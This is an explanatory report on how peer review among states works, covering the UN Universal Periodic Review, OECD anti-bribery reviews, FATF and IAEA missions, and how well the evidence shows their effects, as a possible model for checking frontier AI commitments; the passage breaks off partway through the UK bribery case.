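# Peer review among states: what it has achieved and whether it suits AI commitments

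## What peer review among states is and how its success can be measured

In peer review among states, officials or experts from some states periodically examine another state's performance against a shared standard. The review usually ends in a published report with recommendations and sometimes ratings. The reviewed state has no legal duty to follow the recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly rich democracies, did the most to develop the method. *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?* (Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg, 2022) counts more than 500 reviews by OECD members of one another's foreign aid between 1962 and 2020. Governments now also use peer review for human rights, trade policy, tax, corruption, money laundering and nuclear safety.

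Four of these regimes have a long enough record to judge. In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), UN member states review one another's human rights records. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery checks whether states punish companies that bribe officials abroad. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries in what it calls mutual evaluations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign experts to review nuclear plants, their regulators and their security.

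Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made public promises about testing and securing those models, and so have several governments. No worldwide body has a right to check whether they keep these promises. Peer review can start without such a right, so it is an obvious candidate for checking them. Whether it would work well depends on what it has changed elsewhere, which is harder to establish than the usual success figures make it seem.

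### How a review runs

Most scholars start from a definition by Fabrizio Pagani of the OECD, which *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions* (Bao and Hall) quotes at length. Pagani describes peer review as a non-adversarial examination that relies on mutual trust and aims to help the reviewed state improve its policy and meet the relevant standard. *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020), a paper for a UN panel, adds Pagani's minimum conditions: a mandate for the review, a standard to measure against, designated reviewers and a set procedure.

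The procedure nearly always begins with a self-report, in which the reviewed state fills in a questionnaire or writes a memorandum about its laws and record. Preparing the report has some use even before anyone abroad reads it, because the government has to assess its own position and can draw up a plan for reform.

Reviewers then gather evidence from other sources. The organisation's secretariat (its permanent staff) does some of this work, and other governments, companies and campaign groups may contribute. In the anti-corruption review of the Organization of American States, civil society groups answer the same questionnaire as the government. In the UPR, according to the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Key Features of Selected Multilateral Review Processes*, UN staff supplement the national report with two files, one containing material from independent experts and UN bodies and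 the other containing material from non-governmental organisations.

Next comes a visit or a hearing. OECD bribery examiners and FATF assessors travel to the country and question officials there. In the UPR, the state instead answers other governments in a session that anyone can watch online. In the OECD's aid reviews, which also involve visits, Iannantuoni and colleagues found that the secretariat assigned examiners largely according to the rules, with little sign of political favour. But the reviewed donors had some influence over which aid-receiving countries the examiners visited, and therefore over the evidence they saw.

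Reviews differ sharply in how the report is then adopted. The OECD bribery group works by "consensus minus one", which means every member must agree to the text except the one it describes. The review under the UN Convention against Corruption gives the reviewed state a say over the wording. Bao and Hall recount the long quarrel that produced this review. Some governments wanted no visits, no publication and no civil society involvement, while others thought a review without these would be worth little. Under the compromise, visits are optional and only a summary must be published. By 2020, a little over half of the reviewed states had allowed the full report to be published.

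The last stage is follow-up, a later check on whether the state carried out the recommendations. FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a more demanding reporting schedule. The OECD bribery group can require a state to repeat an evaluation. By contrast, Carraro and Jongen describe a gap of more than ten years in the Organization of American States between some recommendations and the first check on them, and they found no systematic follow-up under the UN corruption convention.

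### Inspection, audit and self-reporting

The IAEA also runs safeguards, which are quite different from peer review. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept them. The agency's own inspectors have a treaty right to visit, and they measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with what the state declared. If the agency's governing board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency's peer review missions, by contrast, go only where a government invites them, and they result in advice on safety or security.

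Private audit uses similar working methods to peer review but differs in accountability. A company normally chooses and pays its auditor and settles the scope by contract, subject to legal requirements. Peer reviewers have no client to please, but they answer to governments, and research cited by Iannantuoni and colleagues found that states in the UPR were more lenient toward their strategic partners.

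When states only report on themselves, nobody checks their accounts. For example, ninety per cent of states in the UN corruption convention reported legal reforms made to comply with it, but Carraro and Jongen consider the review's effect hard to verify because the states supplied the information themselves.

### Four routes of influence

Nobody can compel a reviewed state to act on a recommendation, but the literature describes four other ways a review could have an effect.

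Peer pressure acts on the officials who attend the meetings. A delegate has to explain to foreign counterparts why nothing has happened since the last meeting, knowing they will be there at the next one. The OECD points out that "today's reviewers will be in the hot seat themselves tomorrow." That makes criticism easier to accept, but it also gives reviewers a reason to be gentle.

Public pressure bypasses the delegates. Once the report is published, journalists, opposition politicians and campaigners can quote it against the government, and a minister who already wants reform can quote it against reluctant colleagues. This requires both publication and people at home who care about the subject. But Carraro and Jongen report that publicity can also stifle frank discussion among the reviewers and the reviewed, which learning depends on.

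Learning requires no pressure. A government may fall short because its officials do not know how to do better, or have never heard how another country solved the same problem. The Australian Treasury's *Peer review in the context of regional integration* (2019) points out that a country's own authorities will nearly always know its circumstances better than the reviewers do. But reviewers can share experience of other systems, and they can also learn from the country they review. Carraro and Jongen found that such learning happens much more when the reviewers are specialists from national ministries than when they are diplomats posted abroad.

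Market pressure means the costs that banks, investors or customers impose when they react to a published result. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) describes how this works for FATF. The organisation publishes a list of countries with serious gaps, banks treat the list as information about risk and move money elsewhere, and the listed country's government changes its laws to stop the losses. This requires that banks find FATF's judgement credible and that the country is already competing for capital. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2021) reports evidence against the second step, in which banks move money away from listed countries. Even if those losses never arrive, the list might still work because governments fear them.

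The routes need to be distinguished because they depend on different features of a review's design. A review that works through learning could stay confidential and be almost as effective, but one that works through markets would have no effect without a public verdict. Even with one, it would not influence a country or company that doesn't need outside money.

### Compliance on paper and compliance in practice

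Compliance on paper means adopting the laws, bodies or policies that a standard asks for. Compliance in practice means enforcing those laws and achieving the change in conduct that the standard was meant to bring about. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2017) call these *de jure* and *de facto* compliance, and complain that most research has looked at the first. Compliance on paper is easier to study because researchers can look up a statute's text and date, whereas bribes leave no such record, since both sides have every reason to hide them.

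The gap between passing a law and enforcing it can be wide. By 2018 all 44 parties to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention had made foreign bribery a crime, but Transparency International, a campaign group, counted only seven that actively enforced the ban. The gap is partly due to a lack of money or skill, and partly to what scholars call mock compliance, where a government formally adopts a rule with no intention of following it. FATF responded by giving countries separate marks for their laws and for how effective those laws are.

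In several of these fields, moreover, the conduct that matters is that of people or companies outside government. Governments sign the bribery convention to stop bribes that companies pay. For a reviewer's recommendation to have that effect, a ministry has to take it up and get it into law, prosecutors need the time and budget to enforce the law, and a sales manager in another country has to decide that a bribe is no longer worth the risk. Frontier AI is similar, because companies train most of the models that governments make promises about.

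### Why the share of recommendations carried out is weak evidence

The handiest measure of success is the share of recommendations that states carry out. It is also one of the least informative.

The share of recommendations a state carries out can overstate a review's effect, because it can include reforms the state would have made anyway. Suppose a state carries out 48 of 100 recommendations within three years, which looks respectable for a procedure with no sanctions. If the government had already planned 40 of those reforms and would have made them without the review, the review can account for at most 8. Of the 60 recommendations that asked for something new, the state carried out 8, or about 13 per cent.

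Even the figure of 8 may be too high, because an election, a scandal or pressure from another organisation may explain some of those changes. Carraro and Jongen warn for that reason against crediting reviews alone with the compliance they record. The figure may also be too low. Governments often abandon plans, and if the review revived some of the 40 that would otherwise have been dropped, those should be credited to it too. The review's effect should be judged against what the government would have done without it, which is not quite the same as what the government had planned.

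Ranking two regimes by the raw share can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose a second review makes tougher recommendations, and the state carries out only 20 out of 100 but had already planned just 2 of those. This review scores less than half as high as the first, although its possible effect, 18 reforms, is more than twice as large.

The selection effect is a false appearance of success that arises when states mainly receive or accept recommendations they would have carried out anyway. A state that is free to decline recommendations will tend to accept the convenient ones, and a friendly reviewer may offer only those. Vague wording adds to the problem. If a recommendation only asks a government to "consider" a measure, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

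*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the classic statement of the problem. In its example, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the fact that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) distinguishes between a treaty that constrains its members and one that merely screens for states that would have complied anyway.

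Meyer's *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* discusses the case of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. The protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels, and the collapse of the Soviet economy after that year had already cut Russia's emissions enormously. Russia could therefore meet its commitment without any climate policy.

Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, whose members had observed that states mostly keep their agreements, that punishment is rare, and that breaches usually come from unclear rules or lack of capacity. On that view, clarification and technical help do more good than threats. Downs and colleagues replied that punishment looks unnecessary because most agreements require so little. In their model of two states cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a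 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but in general, states are more tempted to break agreements that require more of them.

If the managerial school is right, peer review is well suited to improving compliance, since a good review clarifies the standard and shows where a government needs help. If Downs and his colleagues are right, it should produce easy reforms but not difficult ones, unless voters or markets punish governments that fail to act, which reviewers cannot do. A high rate of implementation is consistent with either view.

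### What stronger evidence looks like

Better evidence requires an estimate of what would have happened without the review. Downs and colleagues propose a crude baseline, the situation when the agreement was signed. Another crude baseline is a projection of the earlier trend. A comparison group is better because it shows what happened over the same years to those outside the regime. The evidence is stronger still if the review's rules changed on a known date, because a resulting shift in conduct should appear only after that date. The measure of conduct should also not depend on the reviewed party's own account.

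Jensen and Malesky did all of this in a study of bribery in Vietnam. They compared foreign firms whose home states belong to the OECD convention, mostly Japanese and South Korean, with firms from states outside it, mostly Taiwan and Singapore. They looked at bribery before and after 2010, when the OECD's third phase of reviews raised the risk of punishment at home. Because the study compares changes in bribery rather than levels, lasting differences between the home states, such as wealth or culture, don't affect the estimate. If bribery fell by 10 percentage points in the first group and rose by 5 in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 points.

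Because managers may not admit to a crime when asked directly, Jensen and Malesky used a list question, which they explain in Good Authority. Half of the managers saw a list of harmless activities and said how many their firm had engaged in, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus an informal payment to speed up paperwork. If the first half averages 2.00 activities and the second 2.25, about a quarter of firms made the payment, but no manager has said whether their own firm did.

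Jensen and Malesky found that after 2010, firms from member states cut their bribes at registration relative to firms from non-member states. But bribery rose among the non-member firms, and the estimate is based on the assumption that member-state firms would otherwise have followed the same trend. They acknowledge that Vietnamese officials may instead have demanded more from non-member firms to make up for lost income. In that case, the reviews raised bribery in the comparison group, and the estimate overstates their effect.

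Researchers cannot use this design for every peer review. The UPR covers every member of the United Nations, so there are no unreviewed states to compare with. Researchers instead have to compare topics, recommendations, or earlier and later reviews.

### The four regimes side by side

The procedures below limit what each regime could achieve by any of the four routes. "Grey list" is the common name for FATF's public list of countries under increased monitoring because of serious gaps they have agreed to close.

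| Regime | Standard | Who reviews | Visit | What is published | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Universal Periodic Review | UN Charter, Universal Declaration, the human rights treaties the state has joined, its own pledges | Other governments, mainly through diplomats | No; public hearing | All reports, the recommendations and the state's answer to each | No sanction; questions at the next review |
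| OECD Working Group on Bribery | 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention and related OECD recommendations | Experts from two states with the secretariat; the whole group adopts the report | Yes | Full report | Extra reporting, a repeat evaluation, public criticism |
| FATF mutual evaluation | FATF Recommendations, plus tests of effectiveness | Trained experts from several countries; the plenary adopts the report | Yes | Full report and ratings | Closer follow-up; grey list; for the worst cases, a call for countermeasures |
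| IAEA peer missions | IAEA safety standards and security guidance | Foreign experts in a team that the IAEA organises | Yes, by invitation | Depends on the host state; security reports mostly stay confidential | Advice, and a follow-up mission if the state invites one |

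## The UN Universal Periodic Review of human rights

The UPR is the only human rights review that covers every member of the United Nations. The General Assembly created it in 2006 along with the Human Rights Council, the 47-member body in Geneva that runs it. The Council replaced the Commission on Human Rights, which critics accused of condemning some governments and sparing others. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, wanted the new Council to be a "chamber of peer review" in which all states would answer for all their human rights obligations (Lane 2026, *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*). The first reviews took place in April 2008. The fourth round of reviews, or cycle, runs from 2022 to 2027.

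### How one review runs

Each state is reviewed about every four and a half years. The review begins with a national report, which the government should prepare after consulting widely within the country, and two files that UN staff add. Campaign groups contribute to one of these files, as do national human rights institutions, the public bodies that many states set up to monitor rights at home. About a month before the hearing, UPR Info, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that helps campaigners use the process, brings them together with the diplomats who will ask the questions.

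The hearing lasts three and a half hours. The reviewed state has 70 minutes to present its report, reply and close, and any other UN member can use the rest. Gianni Magazzeni, who ran the UN's UPR branch until 2023, writes in the foreword to Lane's book that about 105 governments typically make recommendations. If they share the remaining 140 minutes equally, each has 80 seconds. That is enough time to read out two or three recommendations but not to follow up on an evasive answer. Early observers found that some delegations made it easier to evade questions by spending most of their time on the opening presentation, or by answering in batches and skipping the awkward ones.

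Who sits in a state's delegation affects what happens after the review, because a foreign ministry can't usually rewrite criminal law or prison rules. The United Kingdom has always sent a minister from the department responsible for human rights at home. But Lane found that ministers responsible for foreign affairs had led half of the delegations in the latest reviews of 28 Western states.

Each government makes its own recommendations, and the other states do not vote on their content. The final report lists all of them, including any that contradict each other. The reviewed state then has until a later Council session to answer each one. The rules let it either "accept" a recommendation or "note" it, which is a polite way of declining. At its fourth review the UK added its own category, "partially accepted", for 15 per cent of the recommendations it received, and six other states did something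 similar at the same Council session.

A government that accepts a recommendation agrees only that other states may ask about it at the next review, which should look at what the government has done about the recommendations it accepted. Governments can also file a progress report halfway through each cycle. Only 89 states have ever done so, 26 of them in all three completed cycles.

### What governments recommend and what they accept

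States now receive far more recommendations than they did in the first cycle. Lane puts the average at 111 per state in that cycle and 210 in the third, and Magazzeni gives a more recent figure of about 280. The UK received 35 at its first review and 331 at its fourth. The most common subjects are treaties that the state has not joined, women's rights, and children's rights.

States accept most of the recommendations they receive. The worldwide acceptance rate was 73 per cent in each of the first two cycles and 75 per cent in the third. Eastern European states accepted more than 80 per cent in every cycle, while Western and Asia-Pacific states accepted between 67 and 70 per cent. The UK accepted 66 per cent at its second review and 41 per cent at its third, the lowest rate in the Western group.

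A high acceptance rate may mean that a government is open to criticism, or that other governments asked it for very little. To help distinguish these cases, Edward McMahon, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, worked with UPR Info on a scale that grades each recommendation by its verb. A call to continue improving national human rights bodies falls in category 2, while a call to establish a human rights unit in the justice ministry falls in category 5, because anyone can check later whether the unit exists. The figures below are Lane's for the third cycle.

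| Category | What the recommendation demands | Share of all recommendations | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share information, or a request directed at other states | 1% | 71% |
| 2 | Continue an existing effort | 20% | 96% |
| 3 | Consider a change | 6% | 51% |
| 4 | Take action of a general kind | 37% | 87% |
| 5 | Take a specific action | 37% | 52% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the make-up of the accepted list. Specific recommendations made up 37 per cent of those that states received, about 26 per cent of those they accepted, and about two thirds of those they declined. Measuring success by the share of accepted recommendations that governments carry out therefore introduces a selection effect, because governments have already removed many of the firmest demands from the list.

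Vagueness only partly explains which recommendations states accept, because they also decline about half of those that merely ask them to consider something. In a 2012 article that Lane quotes, McMahon and Marta Ascherio explain that these often concern subjects on which the government refuses to be seen changing its position at all, as when Western states ask African ones to decriminalise same-sex relations. Asking a government only to consider such a change doesn't make the request easier to accept, since the government would have to report back on its deliberations. A specific recommendation, on the other hand, can be easy to carry out, for instance when it asks a government to sign a treaty whose terms its laws already meet. States seem to avoid recommendations that would hurt them politically, and the scale measures this only roughly.

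### How much governments carry out

No UN body keeps a central record of which recommendations states have implemented. The available figures come mainly from two organisations in Geneva and cover only the first cycle.

For *On the road to implementation* (2012), UPR Info contacted governments, campaign groups and national human rights institutions in 66 countries about two years after their reviews. It received 253 contributions from civil society, 6 from national institutions and 7 mid-term reports from governments. Of the 3,134 recommendations with a usable assessment, states had fully carried out 391 and partly carried out 859, or 40 per cent in total. A recommendation counted as partly carried out if the state had taken some action. Those counted as fully carried out were often treaty ratifications, since outsiders can confirm these most easily.

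The 66 countries had received 6,542 recommendations, so more than half received no verdict. Some action was recorded on 1,250, or 19 per cent of the total. The true figure could be a good deal higher, but nobody can say by how much, because campaigners are more likely to comment on subjects they follow, and those may not be typical.

UPR Info later extended the work to 165 countries in *Beyond Promises* (2014), and the Universal Rights Group, a think tank, published a study of 74 countries in 2016. Lane compares the two studies and attributes most of the difference between them to the people who supplied the verdicts.

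| Study | Countries | Time since the review | Main source of the verdicts | Fully carried out | Partly carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPR Info, 2012 | 66 | About 2 years | Civil society | 12% | 27% |
| UPR Info, 2014 | 165 | About 2 years | Civil society | 18% | 30% |
| Universal Rights Group, 2016 | 74 | About 4 years | Governments' own reports | 48% | 20% |

The later studies give totals of 48 and 68 per cent, but the gap is much wider for full implementation. In Latin America and the Caribbean, UPR Info's informants considered 12 per cent of recommendations fully carried out, while the governments' reports put the figure at 53 per cent. Two more years of work could explain some of this difference but are unlikely to explain all of it. UPR Info had already noticed in 2012 that when only the government replied, nearly all recommendations were reported as fully or partly carried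 out.

Lane averages the two studies and gets 33 per cent fully carried out, 25 per cent partly and 36 per cent not at all. He reasons that governments and their critics are biased in opposite directions. But an average cancels two biases only if they are about equal in size, and these studies also differ in their countries and dates. The two results are safer treated as a range that depends on whom one believes. There is no comparable study of the second or third cycle. Lane thinks implementation has probably fallen since the first, because states now receive many more recommendations.

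In the 2012 study, states had acted on 50 per cent of the recommendations they accepted and 15 per cent of those they rejected. The selection effect alone would produce a gap, so the 35-point difference does not measure the effect of a public promise. UPR Info called the result obvious, reasoning that strong recommendations are less likely to be implemented. Its figures by category fit that explanation, as states were least likely to act on specific recommendations and most likely to act on the weakest ones.

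Fourteen countries had acted on about 50 of the rejected recommendations, including 12 in China, 9 in Malaysia and 6 in Canada. Those in China concerned the death penalty in particular. UPR Info suggests that some governments reject recommendations in Geneva to avoid committing themselves, then act on them at home, where foreign pressure feels less direct. It also suggests that campaigners sometimes use a rejected recommendation to start a domestic debate. If either explanation is right, counting only accepted recommendations would miss some of the review's influence. But the governments may have had their own reasons for acting, in which case the 15 per cent roughly shows how often states do what a recommendation asks without having promised anything.

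Researchers have often credited the review with changes without showing that it caused them. Lane cites the legal scholar Damian Etone, who found that Nigeria had implemented 45 per cent of its recommendations and took this as a sign of the review's contribution. UPR Info likewise published ten national success stories as direct results of the review. Lane accepts that the review may have been the main cause in these cases, but points out that neither study proved it.

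### A law in Fiji and a missing institution in Japan

Individual cases can give better evidence than percentages that a review led to a reform, if the recommendation is precise and the reform follows quickly. Fiji is one of the clearer cases. At its review in October 2014, other governments urged it to remove the death penalty from its military law, the only part of its legislation that still allowed executions. Fiji's parliament did so in February 2015, after the provision had stood unchanged for decades.

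This was also about as easy as a reform can be. Fiji had carried out its last execution in 1964 and had abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes in 1979. The review probably explains why parliament acted in early 2015 rather than some years later, and perhaps why it acted at all. But the reform only brought the law into line with what Fiji had long practised, so no prisoner's treatment changed.

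Japan's experience was different. At its first review in 2008, several governments recommended that it create a national human rights institution independent of the government, as UN principles require. Japan agreed to follow this up. The recommendation was specific, Japan had the money and skill to carry it out, and many comparable democracies already had such a body. The government sent a bill to parliament in November 2012, but it lapsed that month when the prime minister called an election, and the next government did not revive it. At Japan's fourth review in January 2023, other states were still asking for the institution.

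The review in Geneva four times gave Japanese campaigners something to quote, but it could not give any politician a reason to spend time on a body that would investigate the state's own officials. Lane argues that the UPR mostly works through domestic actors, above all governments, parliaments and courts, who use a recommendation to support a case they already want to make. On that account, since Fiji's leaders had little to lose and Japan's leaders would have gained little, the two outcomes aren't surprising.

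### Do friendly states go easy on each other?

Critics of the UPR have long complained that governments use it to praise their allies and attack their rivals. An ally can fill its 80 seconds of speaking time with congratulations and a request to continue the good work, and expect the same in return at its own review. The reviewed state then accepts the request and reports a success at the next review.

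The best evidence that politics affects the recommendations is Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten's 2018 study, *The Relational Politics of Shame*, which compared how governments treat different states in the UPR. They found that relations between two governments affect both whether one makes recommendations to the other and how demanding those are, and that strategic partners are treated more gently. The share of recommendations that ask a state only to continue something rose from 14 per cent in the first cycle to 20 per cent in the third, which could mean that the process is becoming softer. Lane suggests a kinder explanation, that states had started reforms after earlier reviews and their peers now wanted them to keep going. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

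Other evidence suggests that leniency has not become the norm. Specific recommendations rose from 34 per cent of the total in the first cycle to 37 per cent in the second, and stayed there in the third. African states, which critics often accuse of shielding one another, received the same share of specific recommendations in the third cycle as Western states. However, these figures are averages over all reviewers, so tougher reviews from rivals could be masking lenient ones from friendly states.

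The design of the UPR also limits how much allies can help a government under review. Any UN member can speak and each recommendation is separate, so an ally can add praise but cannot delete a rival's criticism. Many recommendations also take up points from campaigners' submissions, so they do not reflect only the reviewing state's foreign policy. Allies can still pad the list with undemanding recommendations. A government that receives 280 recommendations can accept 200 undemanding ones, decline the rest and announce an acceptance rate of 71 per cent.

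Terman and Voeten also found that governments were more willing to accept criticism from a strategic partner than from a rival, whose criticism they could dismiss as hostility. This makes partners' leniency more damaging, because the reviewers most likely to be heard tend to hold back.

### Pressure without much accuracy or learning

States also report to the UN treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts who don't represent governments. Each committee monitors one of the nine core human rights treaties, examines only the states that have joined that treaty, and questions their delegations in far more detail than the UPR allows. Comparing the treaty bodies with the UPR shows fairly directly how a review changes when governments conduct it.

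Valentina Carraro's *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019) compares the UPR with the treaty bodies, using interviews and a survey of people who take part in the reviews. They rated the UPR highly for the pressure it puts on states, but less highly as a source of accurate information about a country's record or as a place where officials learn how to do better. They rated the treaty bodies higher on both of these.

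The procedure helps to explain the ratings. A minister who might send a junior official to face a committee of experts is more likely to come in person when a hundred governments are speaking and anyone can watch online. Attendance records support this, since states almost always appeared at the UPR but did so much less reliably before the treaty bodies. But a diplomat with 80 seconds to speak and a foreign ministry brief is poorly placed to establish what happens in a country's prisons, let alone explain how another prison service solved the same problem.

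Carraro's evidence concerns what participants believe rather than what governments later do. Diplomats who have prepared for months may overrate the pressure they felt, and people who work in a system have some interest in thinking that it matters. Still, they had no obvious reason to rate the same process highly on one count and poorly on the others, so the contrast is more convincing than the praise, and it also fits the implementation figures. Pressure of this kind seems able to get a government to attend, answer and make easy reforms, but there is much less sign that it produces difficult ones.

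### The United States stays away

Supporters of the UPR have always been proudest of its attendance record. Before 2025 only one state, Israel, had failed to appear for its hearing. It stayed away in early 2013, citing the Council's bias, but resumed cooperation and was reviewed later that year. Other lapses were smaller. Cabo Verde submitted no national report in the first cycle, and Myanmar's delegation missed the 2021 session at which the Council adopted the report on the country's third review.

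The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the Human Rights Council in 2025. The country could still have taken part in the UPR, which covers all UN members whether or not they sit on the Council. C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System* points out that the United States also left the Council during Trump's first term but kept taking part in the reviews. This time it also stopped making recommendations to other states. Its national report was due on 4 August 2025, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *U.S. Failure to Participate in Scheduled Human Rights Review Betrays Nation's Values* (2025), but the United States never submitted one. Later that month it announced it would boycott the review.

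On 7 November 2025 the Council's president noted that the American delegation was absent. NDTV's *US Fails To Appear For Its Mandatory UN Human Rights Review* reports that China's representative complained of a "lack of respect" for the process. Cuba's representative said Washington was afraid of the result. The Council called on the United States to resume cooperation and moved the review to November 2026. It also left open an earlier date, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025).

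The United States also missed the rescheduled review on 10 November 2026, after a year's delay, and the Council postponed it again, to January 2027. paNOW's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the decision without a vote, citing "continued non-cooperation". The State Department had said beforehand that "we give no credibility to the agency", and accused the Council of failing to condemn the worst violators. According to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026), Washington also argued that taking part would imply support for the Council.

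The Council cannot hold a review without the state concerned. If the delegation stays away, there is no hearing, so other governments make no recommendations and Americans have nothing to hold their government to at the next review. So far the Council has only set another date and urged the United States to return. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked that the UN human rights chief instead present an update on the United States in early 2027.

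Nearly every government has attended for almost twenty years, although there is no penalty for staying away, which is some evidence that peer pressure works. Most evidently thought that staying away would embarrass them more than being questioned. The American case shows that this pressure depends on a government fearing embarrassment. The United States openly rejects the Council's authority, so absence causes it little embarrassment, and it is powerful enough not to worry much about what the other delegations think.

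It is not yet clear whether others will copy it. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that when the leading global power neither attends nor justifies its absence, "you are in big trouble". Nicaragua has already stopped cooperating partway through its review. ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, records that the country attended its hearing and received recommendations but then missed the adoption of its report, which the Council has since postponed three times. The groups want the Council to deal with both cases during the current cycle. The Council has to decide by its 64th session when the fifth cycle will begin, and governments are already discussing how that cycle should work.

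## OECD peer reviews, above all on foreign bribery

The OECD reviews fewer countries than the UPR does and spends much longer on each. Most of its reviews only offer advice. It publishes an economic survey of each member roughly every two years. OECD economists write a draft on whatever they consider most pressing, such as pensions or housing, and a committee of member governments discusses it. The country under review helps to agree the final text. Environmental performance reviews take place about once a decade. In the development aid reviews, officials from two donor countries examine a third donor's programme.

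Researchers know little about what this advice changes. Every member receives an economic survey, so there are no unreviewed members to compare with. A finance ministry already preparing a reform can also encourage the OECD to write about it, so the selection effect is likely to be strong. The political scientists Tony Porter and Michael Webb observed that national officials use foreign peers' support in arguments with other departments. That gives an advisory review some influence, but only where somebody in government already wants the change. Research on South Korea's aid programme also suggests that such reviews achieve little without domestic political support.

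In the Working Group on Bribery, reviewers have a commercial reason to be strict. The 1997 convention requires each member to prosecute its own companies and citizens for bribing officials abroad. The United States had done this alone since 1977, under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). American companies complained that the law cost them contracts, because many European governments tolerated foreign bribes and let companies deduct them from their taxes. In 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate a common rule.

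Each member still gains if its own exporters can bribe while everyone else's cannot, so each wants to know whether the others are enforcing the ban. A delegate who is lenient toward a competitor's home government harms companies in the delegate's own country. Governments in the UPR have no comparable stake in how other countries run their prisons.

### How the Working Group reviews a country

The group meets four times a year in Paris. Its 47 members account for over two thirds of world exports, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). It has reviewed them in four phases, and a country can't move to the next phase until it has made enough progress on the current one.

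| Phase | Began | What the group examines | On-site visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 1990s | Whether the country's laws meet the convention's standard | No |
| 2 | Early 2000s | Whether the authorities apply those laws | Yes, about a week |
| 3 | 2010 | Investigations, prosecutions and penalties, plus unfinished business from Phase 2 | Yes, shorter |
| 4 | 2016 | Enforcement again, plus problems specific to the country | Yes |

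From Phase 2 onwards, two member states supply the lead examiners, who work with support from OECD staff. The examiners read the answers to a questionnaire from the country under review, then travel there to question prosecutors, police, judges and ministry officials. They also hear from companies, lawyers, accountants, journalists and campaign groups, whose accounts may differ from those of the officials.

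Since Phase 3 the examiners have gone through individual cases, asking what prosecutors did about each allegation. That makes it harder for a government to use a well-drafted statute to conceal weak enforcement. Jensen and Malesky quote the Phase 3 report on Australia, which criticised the country because 28 referrals to the federal police had led to prosecutions in only one case. The first Phase 3 report, on the United States, was much more favourable. The OECD (2010) said that American authorities had held 71 individuals and 88 companies to account since 2002, though it also wanted the US government to hear companies' views on facilitation payments, the small sums that speed up routine official business.

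The examiners then present a draft to the whole group. Under the consensus-minus-one rule, the reviewed state can correct errors and argue about the wording but can't block the report. Delegates care a great deal about how the result will look at home. One said their side sometimes spent longer negotiating the press release than the report.

Reviewed countries report back after the evaluation, and the group itself decides which recommendations they have carried out. This avoids one weakness of the UPR figures, which depend heavily on whether governments or campaigners make that judgment. National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025) reports that, three years after its Phase 4 evaluation, Spain had fully carried out 15 of 70 recommendations, partly carried out 21, and not carried out 34.

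Members also answer questions between evaluations. At the start of each meeting, delegates take turns reporting on new laws and cases. If a country falls behind, the group can demand extra reports, write to the responsible minister, or send a delegation to meet senior politicians, as it has done in Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Russia and Sweden. It can also issue a critical press statement in the country's own language, or order a second or even a third evaluation in the same phase.

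The group used its milder measures in two cases in March 2025. The OECD (2025) recorded that the members monitoring Hungary welcomed its revised action plan, and that the group agreed to send a letter from its chair and check again in June. Denmark had missed the deadlines for its follow-up reports and apologised, but the group still invited its ambassador to the next meeting. Beyond such measures, the group has little to use against a government that doesn't care. Drago Kos, a former chair, said that "we cannot literally force them to do anything."

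### The United Kingdom: from the BAE inquiry to the Bribery Act

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into payments that the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had allegedly made to win contracts in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and the British government said lives were at risk. Article 5 of the convention requires prosecutors to disregard national economic interest and relations with other states. The government argued that national security was a different matter. In July 2008 Britain's highest court ruled the decision lawful.

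The Working Group expressed serious concern within weeks and in March 2007 ordered a repeat of the Phase 2 evaluation. Its concerns went well beyond BAE, because Britain still relied on bribery statutes from 1889, 1906 and 1916. To convict a company, prosecutors generally had to prove that someone at the very top was personally guilty, which is difficult when a large firm sells through agents abroad. The group had asked for a new law in 2005, but Britain still had not passed one when examiners returned in 2008. Their report that October warned that business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully.

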